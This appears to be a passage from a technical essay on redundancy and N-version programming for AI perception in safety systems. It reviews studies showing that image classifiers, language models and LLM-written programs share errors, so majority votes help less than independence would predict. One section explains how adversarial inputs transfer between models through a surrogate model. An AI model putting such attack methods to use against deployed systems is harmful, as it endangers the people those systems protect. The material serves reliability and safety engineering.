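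If an input defeats more than half of all possible programs, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one hypothetical case, seven versions did best, and adding more made the system worse. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions of one specification. The problem matters again because a project might now be able to afford 17 versions, and a vote among them would still fail on inputs that most of them get wrong.

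The model describes averages over all possible programs. Two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs, and estimating θ(x) for a new task would take many more versions than any normal project builds. Littlewood and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands make a system that fails once in a million, so someone has to measure the combined system's reliability.

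To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. The number rises in proportion as the permitted failure rate falls, so a target of one failure in a million demands takes about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at the reliability required of life-critical systems.

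### When different methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). In their extension, each development method has its own population of programs and therefore its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B,

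P(both versions fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, joint failures are rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently, which cannot happen on average in the original model.

For example, suppose one model uses an ordinary camera and misses 40% of workers in the dark, and another uses a thermal camera and misses 40% of workers in hot air. Each condition applies to 10% of pictures, and neither model misses anyone otherwise, so each misses 4% overall. If it is never dark and hot at once, the models never miss the same worker. If darkness and heat are unrelated, both models miss in 0.16% of pictures, the same as if their misses were independent. If it is hot whenever it is dark, both miss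 in 1.6%. The benefit of the second channel depends on the conditions at the factory as well as on the two designs.

### The error-dependency formulas

Designers rarely know the difficulty of every input, but they can run two channels on the same labelled test set and count how often they err together. The *error dependency*, α, is the share of one channel's errors that the other channel also makes. If each channel errs on a share p of inputs, then

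P(both channels wrong) = α × p.

By the definition of α, independent channels have α = p. An α of 0 is better than independence because it means that the channels never err on the same input. If the channels have different error rates, α depends on which channel comes first. For example, version 20 made all of version 8's errors, but version 8 made only about 35% of version 20's.

A 2oo3 vote on a yes-or-no output is wrong when at least two channels are wrong. There are three pairs, so adding up their joint errors gives 3αp. This sum counts an input three times instead of once if all three channels are wrong, so twice the share of such inputs has to come off. If the third channel repeats an error shared by the other two with the same probability α, all three are wrong on α²p of inputs, and

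P(2oo3 vote wrong) = 3αp − 2α²p = (3α − 2α²)p.

The formula assumes that all three channels have the same error rate and every pair has the same α. The assumption about the third channel holds exactly when inputs are either easy for every channel or equally hard for all of them, as in the example of the crouching worker. That example has p = 0.05 and α = 0.4, which gives these results:

| Outcome | Independent errors | α = 0.4 |
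|---|---|---|
| One channel wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Two channels both wrong | 0.25% | 2% |
| Two channels disagree | 9.5% | 6% |
| 2oo3 vote wrong | 0.7% | 4.4% |

Three models with a majority vote are wrong on 4.4% of inputs, compared with 5% for one model, so tripling the computing reduces errors by 12%. Two models do better if the machine can stop whenever they disagree. They are both wrong on 2% of inputs, and the machine stops on another 6%. If all three models had to agree, they would all be wrong on 0.8% of inputs and disagree on 9%. When models share this many errors, using the extra channels to detect disagreement is much safer than using them to vote, provided that the process can tolerate the stops.

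If α is above 0.5 but below 1, the formula predicts that the vote will be wrong more often than a single channel. In the easy-or-hard picture, more than half of all possible models are then wrong on every hard input, so a majority vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs than one model is.

The formula gives a good estimate for Knight and Leveson's programs. Averaged over all pairs, α was about 0.018, roughly 26 times the average failure rate. With these numbers, the formula gives a 2oo3 failure rate of 0.004%, in line with the average they reported. This mainly confirms the 3αp term, because α is too small for the other term to matter.

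With a larger α, the assumption about the third channel matters a great deal. With p at 0.05 and α at 0.4, the vote is wrong on only 2% of inputs if the third model shares every error that the other two share. If the three models are never all wrong on the same input, the vote is wrong on 6%, which is worse than a single model's 5%. Designers of a three-channel system should therefore count triple errors directly instead of relying on α alone. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation number could describe dependence, because the chance of a joint error is likely to vary from input to input.

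Improving the individual channels can also raise α. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose further training removes only errors that the models do not share, so that p falls from 5% to 3% while each pair still errs together on 2% of inputs. Then α rises from 0.4 to 0.67. By the formula, the vote's error rate falls from 4.4% to 3.3%, but that is now higher than a single model's 3%.

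### The beta factor for hardware

Engineers have long used a similar number for equipment. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from a common cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts, that disables all the channels at once. They treat the remaining failures as independent. (Machida's β for a second picture is a different quantity, closer to α.) If each of two channels has a probability q of being out of action, then

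P(both channels out) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the result is about 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 that independence would give. Most of it comes from common causes, even though they account for only one failure in 20. Engineers typically set β to a few percent, based on failure records or on checklists that score protective measures such as physical separation.

A typical hardware β can't be assumed to apply to AI models, even though the term βq looks just like αp. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on the NASA-led experiment, cautions that gains from redundant hardware depend on independent wear and do not automatically carry over to software. Learned errors are systematic faults, so wear does not cause them.

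The two numbers also come from different evidence. Records from many plants can help to estimate β for a common type of valve, but α depends on the particular models and mix of inputs. If the factory switches from orange overalls to dark ones, α can change even if the models stay the same. α has to be measured on the models in use, as the next section describes.

The beta factor also assumes that a common cause disables every channel, whereas a hard picture may cause only two of three models to err. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.4, the beta-factor model predicts that a 2oo3 majority vote errs on about 2.3% of inputs, roughly half of the 4.4% from the α formula.

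### A fivefold reduction in risk?

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko claim that adding a second, different AI model can reduce a system's risk by a factor of five. They compare a system of two identical models with a system of two different ones, and measure the share of inputs on which each system behaves unsafely or unpredictably. If the models are identical, this share includes every input that the model handles badly, but if they differ, it includes only the inputs that both handle badly. The reduction in risk is the share for identical models divided by the share for different ones.

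In their example, the first share is 0.1 and the second is 0.02, so the risk falls by a factor of 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. They assumed both numbers and did not train any models or measure any overlap. In the notation used here, p = 0.1 and α = 0.2. Since the risk falls from p to αp, the reduction is always 1/α, and the fivefold figure only restates the assumed overlap. The reduction would be 2.5-fold if α were 0.4, 1.25-fold if α were 0.8, and tenfold if the errors were independent (α = 0.1).

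Even after accounting for that overlap, the real gain would probably be smaller than calculated. The calculation leaves out failures of the hardware and of the equipment that checks the channels and switches between them. If these parts fail 1% of the time in either design, the total risk falls from 10.9% to 3.0%, a 3.7-fold reduction. The calculation also gives every input the same weight, although a factory camera captures some scenes thousands of times a day and others once a year. If the inputs that both models get wrong are common ones, the second model helps less than calculated.

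## Do AI models trained on similar data fail on the same inputs?

AI models trained for the same task share many of their errors, far more than if they failed independently. The measured overlap depends partly on what researchers count. The error dependency α is how often a second model is wrong when the first is. Many studies of language models take the questions both models got wrong and count how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Studies of numerical answers measure whether the models' errors go in the same direction.

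### Image classifiers trained on the same pictures

*On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) compares three kinds of classifier, all trained on the same 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits and tested on 10,000 others. They were: a convolutional neural network, which is a standard design for images; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a support vector machine, which calculates boundaries between the classes. These methods have very little in common, so this was a good test of whether different algorithms make different errors.

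The network misread 109 digits, the forest 293 and the support vector machine 296. The network and the forest misread 82 of the same digits, compared with about 3 if their errors were independent. The forest therefore misread 75% of the digits that the network misread, and the support vector machine misread 67% of them. The network misread only 28% of the digits that the forest misread, because it made far fewer errors overall.

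Machida estimated that a 2oo3 vote would be wrong on 193 digits. If the models' errors were independent, it would be wrong on about 15. The network alone was wrong on 109. The vote would do worse than the network because the other two models would correct it on the 20 digits that only it got wrong, but outvote it on 104 digits where both of them were wrong and it was right. In general, a three-model vote beats its best member only if the other two models correct more errors than they introduce.

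Machida repeated the test with three neural networks that had different arrangements of layers, and then with 2,520 pictures of Belgian traffic signs. The last column of the table, calculated from his error counts, includes every picture that at least two models got wrong, even if they gave different wrong labels.

| Three models | Pictures | Best model wrong | All three wrong | 2oo3 vote wrong |
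|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three algorithms | 10,000 | 109 | 66 | 193 |
| Digits, three neural networks | 10,000 | 89 | 29 | 90 |
| Signs, three algorithms | 2,520 | 130 | 86 | 230 |
| Signs, three neural networks | 2,520 | 130 | 64 | 149 |

The vote did not beat the best model in any of the four cases. It came closest with the three digit networks, whose accuracies were more similar than those of the three algorithms. The networks still shared about half their errors.

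The extra models were more useful for detecting errors. All three digit algorithms were wrong on 66 pictures, so a system that answered only when they agreed would make at most 66 errors, compared with 109 for the network alone. But it would give no answer on at least 373 pictures.

A majority vote can discard a correct answer, as happened with some of the 45 stop signs in the test. The simplest network recognised all 45, although it made the most errors of the three overall. The other two missed three and four signs respectively, including two of the same signs, so a majority vote would miss those two. Two signs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the least accurate model overall can be the best one on a critical class.

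Machida also gave the first network altered copies of the digits. With a little random noise added, the network repeated 85% of its original errors. With the digits shifted two pixels to the left, it repeated 64%, a smaller share than the random forest repeated on the unaltered pictures. But the shift also raised the network's total errors from 109 to 393, so low overlap alone doesn't make a second channel useful.

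Object detectors show a similar pattern. In Nagao and Machida's driving simulator, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, two versions of one design, were both wrong on about 15.6% of objects, counting false detections. YOLOv8n and FCOS, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.8%. Nagao and Machida conclude that similar architectures share more errors. But of the 21 pairs they tested, YOLOv5n and SSD shared the most errors, despite having different designs. SSD was a weak detector, so these figures reflect the models' accuracy as well as their architecture.

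### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Large language models are the best-measured example of models trained on similar data. Their developers all train them on large parts of the public internet, and public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two of these leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

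These percentages measure how well comparing two models' answers can detect that both are wrong. They are not values of α, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. On Helm, a system that stopped whenever an average pair disagreed would miss about 60% of the questions that both models got wrong. The random baseline of 33% is also too low, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even two people who had never read the same books might match more often than that.

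Kim and colleagues also found that two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. The errors of more accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for these features. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the rate of matching, compared with 2 points for coming from the same company.

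The study does not establish why accuracy has this effect. A weak model probably gets many questions wrong by guessing, so its errors are scattered over all the wrong options. A strong model gets those questions right, and the ones it still misses more often have one convincing wrong option. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two strong models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also point to research suggesting that different language models represent information internally in similar ways.

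Models from different companies can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Shared errors also make models less reliable at marking each other's answers. In the researchers' tests, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

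*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including more recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model.

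Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's result to correlated errors, which is largely right. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be correct about 98% of the time. But the vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7% accuracy, the same weight as the best. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best.

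The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer but no unsupervised voting rule can recover it. The figure is much less informative than it looks, because with four options, 15 random guessers would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of questions.

### Forecasts and estimates that err in the same direction

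When models output numbers, averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but not errors in the same direction. If N models have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent models would.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions that had already been resolved. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, averaging 0.77. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely left the average almost unchanged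 at 0.78.

Part of this correlation comes from the scoring. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% probability of heads for every coin toss. Neither has made a mistake, yet their errors have a correlation of 1, because both are 0.5 too high after every tail and 0.5 too low after every head. Any unpredictable event adds to the correlation in this way. Spiro compares his result with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, in which people answered different questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error.

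In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoided the coin-toss problem by using questions with fixed answers. A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They gave 529 of these questions to 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and measured errors in powers of ten. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so they could separate the model's average error on a question from the random variation between its answers.

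The models' average errors on each question correlated with each other at 0.83. A few questions with extreme answers inflated this number. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so the models made huge errors in the same direction on questions with very small or very large answers. Methods that limit the influence of extreme values gave a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, which is the better estimate for ordinary questions and still shows a large overlap.

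Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%, because nearly all the error was the same each time. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Letting the models see and revise each other's answers made them agree much more, but their shared error on each question stayed the same. Agreement after discussion is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

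Mixing models helped more. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model. The average accuracy of a mixture's members predicted its error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors predicted very little of it. That may be because these models differed so much in accuracy. They were also small by current standards and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact numbers may not apply to the strongest models.

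### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write the versions for N-version programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed.

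On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. The difference matters because safety systems are often most needed in unusual conditions.

The researchers also measured how much of the possible benefit majority voting achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

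An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 would mean that it added nothing. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44, so adding programs barely changed effectiveness. When one model had written all the programs in a group, the scores fell to 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five. Changing the prompt or programming language made less difference than changing the model.

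Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five. These levels need some caution because, by the paper's counts, only about 68% of the programs that passed the filter also passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with 0.88. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the better model reached alone.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less similar failures, measured by whether two programs failed the same tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured how often two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Strong models might fail together less often but still give matching answers when they do.

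Reading the faulty programs revealed more overlap than the test results did. On one problem about how values are connected on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignoring its layout. Programs with the same flaw can fail different tests in one set and the same tests in another, so an α measured on one set of inputs may be too low for the next.

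*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* offers the most direct comparison with human programmers. The researchers had AI agents write 48 versions of Knight and Leveson's missile program and ran them on a million random inputs. Single versions failed 387 times on average, and majority votes of three failed 131 times, about a third as often. The programs by Knight and Leveson's students failed more often, about 700 times per million, but groups of three failed only about 40 times. The agents' programs therefore seem to have shared more of their failures, although the two experiments used different random inputs. The formula given earlier gives an α of roughly 0.12 for the agents and 0.018 for the students.

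### Which causes can the studies separate?

Models trained on the same data can have the same gaps, like the one for dark overalls in the factory example. None of these studies shows how much of the overlap comes from such gaps, because none trained otherwise identical models on separately collected data and measured their shared errors. Spiro found that people's forecasts made before ChatGPT had much the same biases as the models', and suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five categories of question, so it is weak evidence.

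*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* came closer by training two copies of a network on separate halves of the digit pictures. In one case, the copies scored 99.42% and 99.56% alone and 99.57% together, almost the same as the 99.58% achieved with all the training pictures. The combination got only one more picture in 10,000 right than the better copy did alone. Two random halves of one collection probably have the same gaps, so this is a poor test of separately collected data.

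Label errors can also make models appear to fail on the same inputs. If the training labels contain a systematic mistake, such as marking seated workers as "clear", every model can learn the same error. If a test label is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong. These studies have checked only for mistakes in the test labels, and only in part. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible label errors, and removing them changed the average error that the models shared on each question by only 5.3%. Label errors were therefore not the main cause in that study. They can matter more for very accurate models, which make so few real errors that false ones can be a larger share of the total.

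Similar architecture explains some of the shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points in matching wrong answers. That is small compared with the 29-point gap between the average pair (42%) and random picks (13%). Models with the same architecture also often start from the same pretrained model, so even those 8 points may partly reflect shared data. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and other pairs. Machida's random forest failed on most of the inputs his neural network got wrong, even though the two work in completely different ways, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

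Some inputs are hard for every model whatever its training, such as a picture too dark to show the worker. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two were about a document the models had not been given, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one contained a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Retraining on different text would not help with a missing document or a contradictory option. Nogueira and colleagues tried to limit the effect of such inputs by analysing edge cases separately, but some tests within each group were still harder than others.

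The studies can show whether models' errors overlap, and sometimes whether they overlap more when the models share a developer or architecture. They mostly cannot show whether the overlap comes from shared training data or from inputs that are hard for any model. To separate these causes, an experiment could train several architectures on each of several independently collected datasets, then test all the models on the same carefully checked pictures. If models with the same training data shared more errors than models with the same architecture but different data, the data would be the likely cause. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy, because new training data can fill a gap in the old data, but detecting a worker the camera cannot see requires a different sensor.

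### Why an attack on one model often works on another

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. In an example Machida mentions, changing one pixel made a network classify a red traffic light as green with over 90% confidence. An attack made for one model often fools others too, which is called *transfer*. An attacker without access to the factory's model can therefore train a similar one, develop the attack on it, and use the result against the real system.

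A simple model shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "person" if the total is high enough. An attacker can lower the total by slightly darkening every pixel with a positive weight and slightly brightening every pixel with a negative one. Each change has only a small effect, but in an image with 10,000 pixels, 10,000 small reductions add up.

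Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, and 60% of them have the same sign as in the first model. The attack made for the first model lowers the second model's total at 6,000 pixels and raises it at 4,000, a net fall of 2,000 steps. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 100 steps, so the attack is about 20 times as effective as random noise. If the two models' weights were unrelated, half the signs would match by chance, and the attack would do no more than noise.

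Real neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to a picture they often behave roughly like this. Models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns, including faint textures that people don't notice but help predict the label. An attack that changes those textures can affect every model that relies on them.

An input that fools one model does not always fool another, and it is generally less likely to when the models are very different. Making the second model wrong is also usually easier than making it give a particular wrong label. The difficulty of forcing a particular label gives no protection in the factory, because the only wrong answer to a picture of a worker is "clear".

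An α measured on ordinary pictures can therefore be far lower than the α under attack, because it averages over the inputs that normally occur, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make all the channels fail. The stronger attack in the weighted-voting study described earlier hurt all three networks, but it is unclear how much of that came from transfer, because the target model is unknown.

### What this means for perception and control

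For a factory camera, the relevant measure is how often both models miss the same worker. The question-answering numbers do not apply, because the legal questions tested knowledge of statutes, while the camera's model has to find people in pictures. Match rates of 60% or 87% are also uninformative for person detectors, because with only two possible outputs, two wrong answers always match.

The general pattern probably does carry over, because it also appears in the tests with pictures. Errors cluster on certain inputs, even very different algorithms make many of the same errors, and an equal vote can be worse than the best model. The evidence from pictures is limited. Machida used small pictures of single digits and signs, and Nagao and Machida used one simulated town. Neither study measured how often several models miss the same person in a real workplace.

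When models control a machine, one shared error can lead to others, a problem these studies did not test. A controller's output affects its next input, so if two steering models both drift slightly to the left, the next picture is taken with the car further left, a position both may have seen rarely in training. Even without feedback, consecutive camera pictures are nearly the same, so two models that miss a worker in one picture will probably miss the same worker in the next. Testers should therefore count whole events, such as a person entering the zone, as well as single pictures.

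Voting can still help. A vote among three agent-written programs failed about a third as often as a single program, and 11,844 of the voting groups in that study had no failures. Nagao and Machida's best vote slightly outperformed their best single detector. Voting tends to help most when the models are similarly accurate and many of their errors differ, or when nobody knows in advance which model will be best. If one model is clearly better than the rest, the results support letting it decide and using the others to raise an alarm when they disagree, provided the process can safely stop.

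## How can channels be built to fail differently?

Two channels can differ in their training, sensors, supplier, hardware and the question they answer. A difference helps only if it removes the cause of a shared error. If two models miss a worker in dark overalls because neither was trained on pictures of such clothes, running one of them on a different chip won't fix the error.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) sorts a trained model's errors by cause. *Approximation error* is the gap between the true rule for the task and the closest rule that this kind of model can represent. *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of all possible inputs. *Optimisation error* arises when training stops at weights that fit the data less well than the best available ones. Faulty inputs and rounding cause further errors.

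A new architecture mainly changes the approximation error, new data the estimation error, and a new random seed the optimisation error.

### Seed, architecture and training data

The *random seed* sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training pictures. Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019) note that image networks differ slightly in classification ability after training. These differences can correct errors on borderline pictures, where a small change in the weights flips the output. But changing the seed doesn't add examples missing from the training data, and it may sometimes have little effect. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, changing the order of the training data did not affect the output.

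Using a different architecture can remove errors that come from the limits of one kind of model, if the architectures differ enough. In the same study, a simple fully connected network misread 160 of 10,000 handwritten digits. A second network with the same design but different numerical precision gave the same wrong answer on 112 of them, while a convolutional network did so on only 19. The overlap was smaller partly because the convolutional network was more accurate, with only 42 errors in total.

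Choosing the most unusual architecture is not a safe rule either. Delseny and colleagues list random forests as inefficient on images, so a forest might differ from a neural network mostly by making more mistakes. Machida's digit tests, described earlier, showed that very different algorithms can share most of the best model's errors when trained on the same pictures.

Training the models on separate data can cover cases missing from one collection, which changing the seed or architecture can't do. The factory might train one model on pictures from its own site and the other on pictures from a site where people wear dark overalls. Randomly splitting one collection, as in the digit experiment described earlier, doesn't add the missing cases, and it leaves each model with only half the data. Designers also need to check what the models learned before the factory's own training began. If both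 started from the same public network, they share its original training data, however different the later pictures are.

### Labels and labelling teams

Models trained on pictures from different places can still learn the same mistake from their labels. A second labelling team may avoid the first team's slips and habits, but not a mistake in instructions that both teams follow. If the instructions say to ignore anyone less than half visible, both sets of labels will omit those people. The teams also share errors if they correct suggestions from the same automatic labelling tool.

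The argument for separate labelling teams is therefore the same as the argument for separate programming teams, and it has the same weakness when the specification is wrong. Separate teams also matter for testing. If the team that labelled the training pictures also labels the test pictures, a model that repeats the team's mistake will be marked correct.

### Different pictures and different sensors

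The easiest way to vary the input is to use a second picture of the same scene. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* took 11 images of the digit 8 that its network misread and rotated each through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network recognised every image at some angles, and 10 of them at around 340 degrees. In use, there would be no way to tell which angle to trust, so a change of output after a small rotation is better used as a warning than to correct errors. Rotating a typical 8 that the network read correctly by up to 10 degrees usually didn't change the output.

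Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba has studied combinations of models and inputs. *Reliability Model and Analysis for Triple-model with Triple-input Machine Learning System* (Wen and Machida, 2022) extends the group's earlier two-channel mathematics to three models that each receive a different input. This gives the system two ways to avoid an error, since another model may interpret a difficult scene correctly or another picture may show it more clearly. The predicted gain depends on how much the channels' errors are assumed to overlap, so designers need measurements from the actual system.

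Later work turned to particular tasks and newer kinds of model. *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (Wen and Machida, 2023) applied measures of overlap to three traffic-sign models. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) combined a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with image models of other designs. The weighted traffic-sign vote described earlier followed in 2025. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) added *rejuvenation*, which restores a module to a clean state so that accumulated faults or attacks don't leave the healthy modules outnumbered.

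Adding a different type of sensor can remove causes of shared failure that adding a second camera cannot. *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) cites a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla's driving system failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. Any model that relies on visible contrast can have trouble with such a scene. A laser scanner measures distance from reflected light, so it doesn't need the trailer to stand out from the sky. However, it has trouble with black surfaces that reflect little light, and thick fog can affect both the scanner and the camera. A single knock can also misalign two sensors mounted on the same bracket.

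### A different question

The second channel can also be given a different task from looking for a person, such as checking whether anything is standing where the factory floor should be empty. A worker in unfamiliar clothes still blocks the view of the floor, so this channel doesn't need training pictures of such clothes. The voter must then treat "object" as if it meant "person", which improves safety but causes more spurious trips, because the arm will also stop for a forgotten trolley.

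Pitale and colleagues also propose asking whether an input resembles the model's training data. They suggest running several detectors for unfamiliar inputs and combining their results in a voter or a plausibility check. One of these detectors, an *isolation forest*, repeatedly splits the data at random values and marks an input as unfamiliar if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

Different mathematical formulas are too weak a basis for the paper's claim that its detectors are diverse. Engineers can apply an isolation forest to the picture itself or to values from inside the neural network. If they use the network's values, any detail that the network discards never reaches the forest. Pitale and colleagues themselves rule out several methods as separate safety mechanisms because those methods work through the network's own probability output. The same concern applies to any detector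 that uses the network's internal values, whatever its formula.

### Suppliers and hardware

Buying the second model from another supplier can change the programming team, tools, architecture and data, but it can also change very little, because suppliers often use the same public datasets and pretrained networks. The almost identical wrong answers from Google's and Writer's models, described earlier, show that having different suppliers is poor evidence that two models differ. A buyer should ask where the data, labels and starting weights came from, and then compare the models' errors.

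Running the channels on separate chips reduces the chance that a memory error or overheating affects both, and using different chip designs can keep them from sharing a design fault. But neither measure changes what the models have learned. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, a trained network gave the same result for one image 10,000 times in a row.

### Choosing a partner by its joint errors

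Since none of these differences guarantees different errors, designers should choose channels by counting how often the candidates fail together. Suppose the factory tests its main model on 1,000 pictures of workers, and the model misses 10. One possible partner misses 12, including 8 that the main model also misses. Another misses 30, but only 2 of those are pictures the main model also misses.

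If either channel can stop the arm, the first pair misses 8 workers and the second pair misses 2. The weaker model is the better partner, although it misses two and a half times as many workers by itself. The factory also needs to count false alarms by running both pairs on pictures of an empty zone, because a partner that outputs "person" for everything would never miss a worker.

The digit networks in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* show the same pattern in real measurements. The main convolutional network was right on 99.58% of 10,000 pictures. The table gives the results when the system accepts an answer only if both networks agree:

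| Partner | Partner's accuracy alone | Both give the same wrong digit | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, lower precision | 99.51% | 21 | 46 |
| Convolutional, higher precision | 99.61% | 24 | 30 |
| Fully connected, lower precision | 98.40% | 19 | 158 |
| Fully connected, higher precision | 98.49% | 17 | 152 |

The fully connected networks made about four times as many errors as the convolutional partners, yet slightly fewer wrong answers passed the agreement check when they were used. They also classified a picture in 8 microseconds, compared with at least 328 for the convolutional networks. However, they produced three to five times as many disagreements. The best and worst partners differed by only 7 accepted errors in 10,000 pictures, so the result illustrates the idea but doesn't prove that one pair is safer.

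Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study the same choice for language models that answer true-or-false questions. They prove that if errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models, so correlated errors are the only reason to choose differently. On one medical exam question, a mixed group averaging 72% accuracy gave the right answer, while a group of GPT models averaging 81% gave the wrong one because most of its members made the same mistake. They picked that question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

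Their selection method adds one model at a time, choosing whichever adds the most information about the right answer. *Mutual information*, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the right answer, X a prediction, E whether a prediction is wrong, j the candidate model and S the group chosen so far, then the candidate adds

I(Y; Xj) − I(Xj; XS) + I(Ej; ES).

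The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises predictions that repeat what the group already provides. The third term, surprisingly, rewards a relationship between the models' errors. Mutual information is also high when one model tends to be right where the others are wrong, and a voter with information about this pattern can use it. Choosing models only for how little they agree would ignore it.

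Turkmen and colleagues report that their formula gave better results than picking the most accurate models on two sets of exam questions and one set of film reviews. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely whether the right answer is true or false, and it is meant to reduce the total number of errors. Neither the assumption nor the goal suits a robot arm, where missing a worker is much worse than a false alarm. A factory should first look at how often channels miss a worker at the same time, then check whether it can tolerate the false alarms.

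They also calculate how far more models can help. In their model, each language model has a hidden score for every question and errs when that score falls below a threshold. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ and each model errs on a share p of questions, then adding models without limit brings the error rate down only to

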